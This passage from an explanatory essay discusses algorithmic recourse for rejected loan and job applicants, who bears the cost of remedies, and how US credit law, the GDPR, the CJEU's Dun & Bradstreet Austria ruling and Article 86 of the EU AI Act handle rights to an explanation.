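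A more basic limitation is that the subsidy, by design, only shortens the distance to getting a card, and people must still cover the rest themselves. That helps Rosa if she can do so, but a government might reasonably prefer to spend the money on training that would make her able to repay.

A lender can object that such interventions are beyond its power. It doesn't set taxes or run schools, and if it paid to raise the incomes of people it had rejected, they could take their improved applications to a competitor. Von Kügelgen and colleagues see who pays as an important difference between the remedies, because constraining the classifier places the cost on the institution that uses it.

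The objection is a good reason not to make lenders solely responsible for Rosa's situation. But it doesn't excuse a bank from correcting its treatment of Maya, or an employer from correcting its treatment of Kenji, because both can do so by changing their own decisions. A bank can also help Rosa within its own business, for example by refinancing an expensive debt. It also has information that governments lack, and could report which groups have no manageable recourse and which requirements stand in their way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that their individual measure of unfairness could help direct support by identifying people whose recourse would have been much easier had they belonged to another group.

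### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the main US and EU rules give rejected people reasons for a decision or grounds to challenge it. None guarantees advice that the person can act on, or recourse that is equally difficult for every group. Some writers on recourse nevertheless see a legal right to recourse emerging.

In the United States, lenders' duty to give principal reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The official commentary has long allowed a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender can therefore comply by naming something the applicant can't change. The Act also prohibits discrimination in lending, but the duty to give reasons doesn't require them to be equally useful to everyone.

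The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, Article 22 entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

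In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand, so a complex formula would not be enough.

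The judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The Court said that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. But it said the main purpose of the explanation was to let people express their views and contest the decision. Telling Maya that she would have got her loan at 28 could serve that purpose, though she can't act on it.

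An actionable list might fall short of the standard, because the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the decision used. If Maya's bank told her only about income and debt, she would not learn that her age and credit history had also counted. The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

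Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, so unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it is not limited to fully automated decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

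It is uncertain whether a rejected applicant can rely on this right, set out in Article 86 of the AI Act, before 2 December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not amend Article 86. But the regulation postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in employment or access to essential services, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

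Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that keeps its current scoring model might therefore owe applicants nothing under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls for guidelines to make explanations "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms". BEUC uses "actionable" differently from recourse research. It wants explanations that help people recognise a violation of their rights and file a complaint, for example under discrimination law. Information about an applicant's race or age could be highly actionable in this sense.

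Checking whether recourse is equal across groups often requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The Omnibus lets more organisations process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to discrimination. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the extended permission does not oblige them to look for bias. If a gap in recourse counts as bias of this kind, a lender might now have a legal basis for comparing recourse between ethnic groups.
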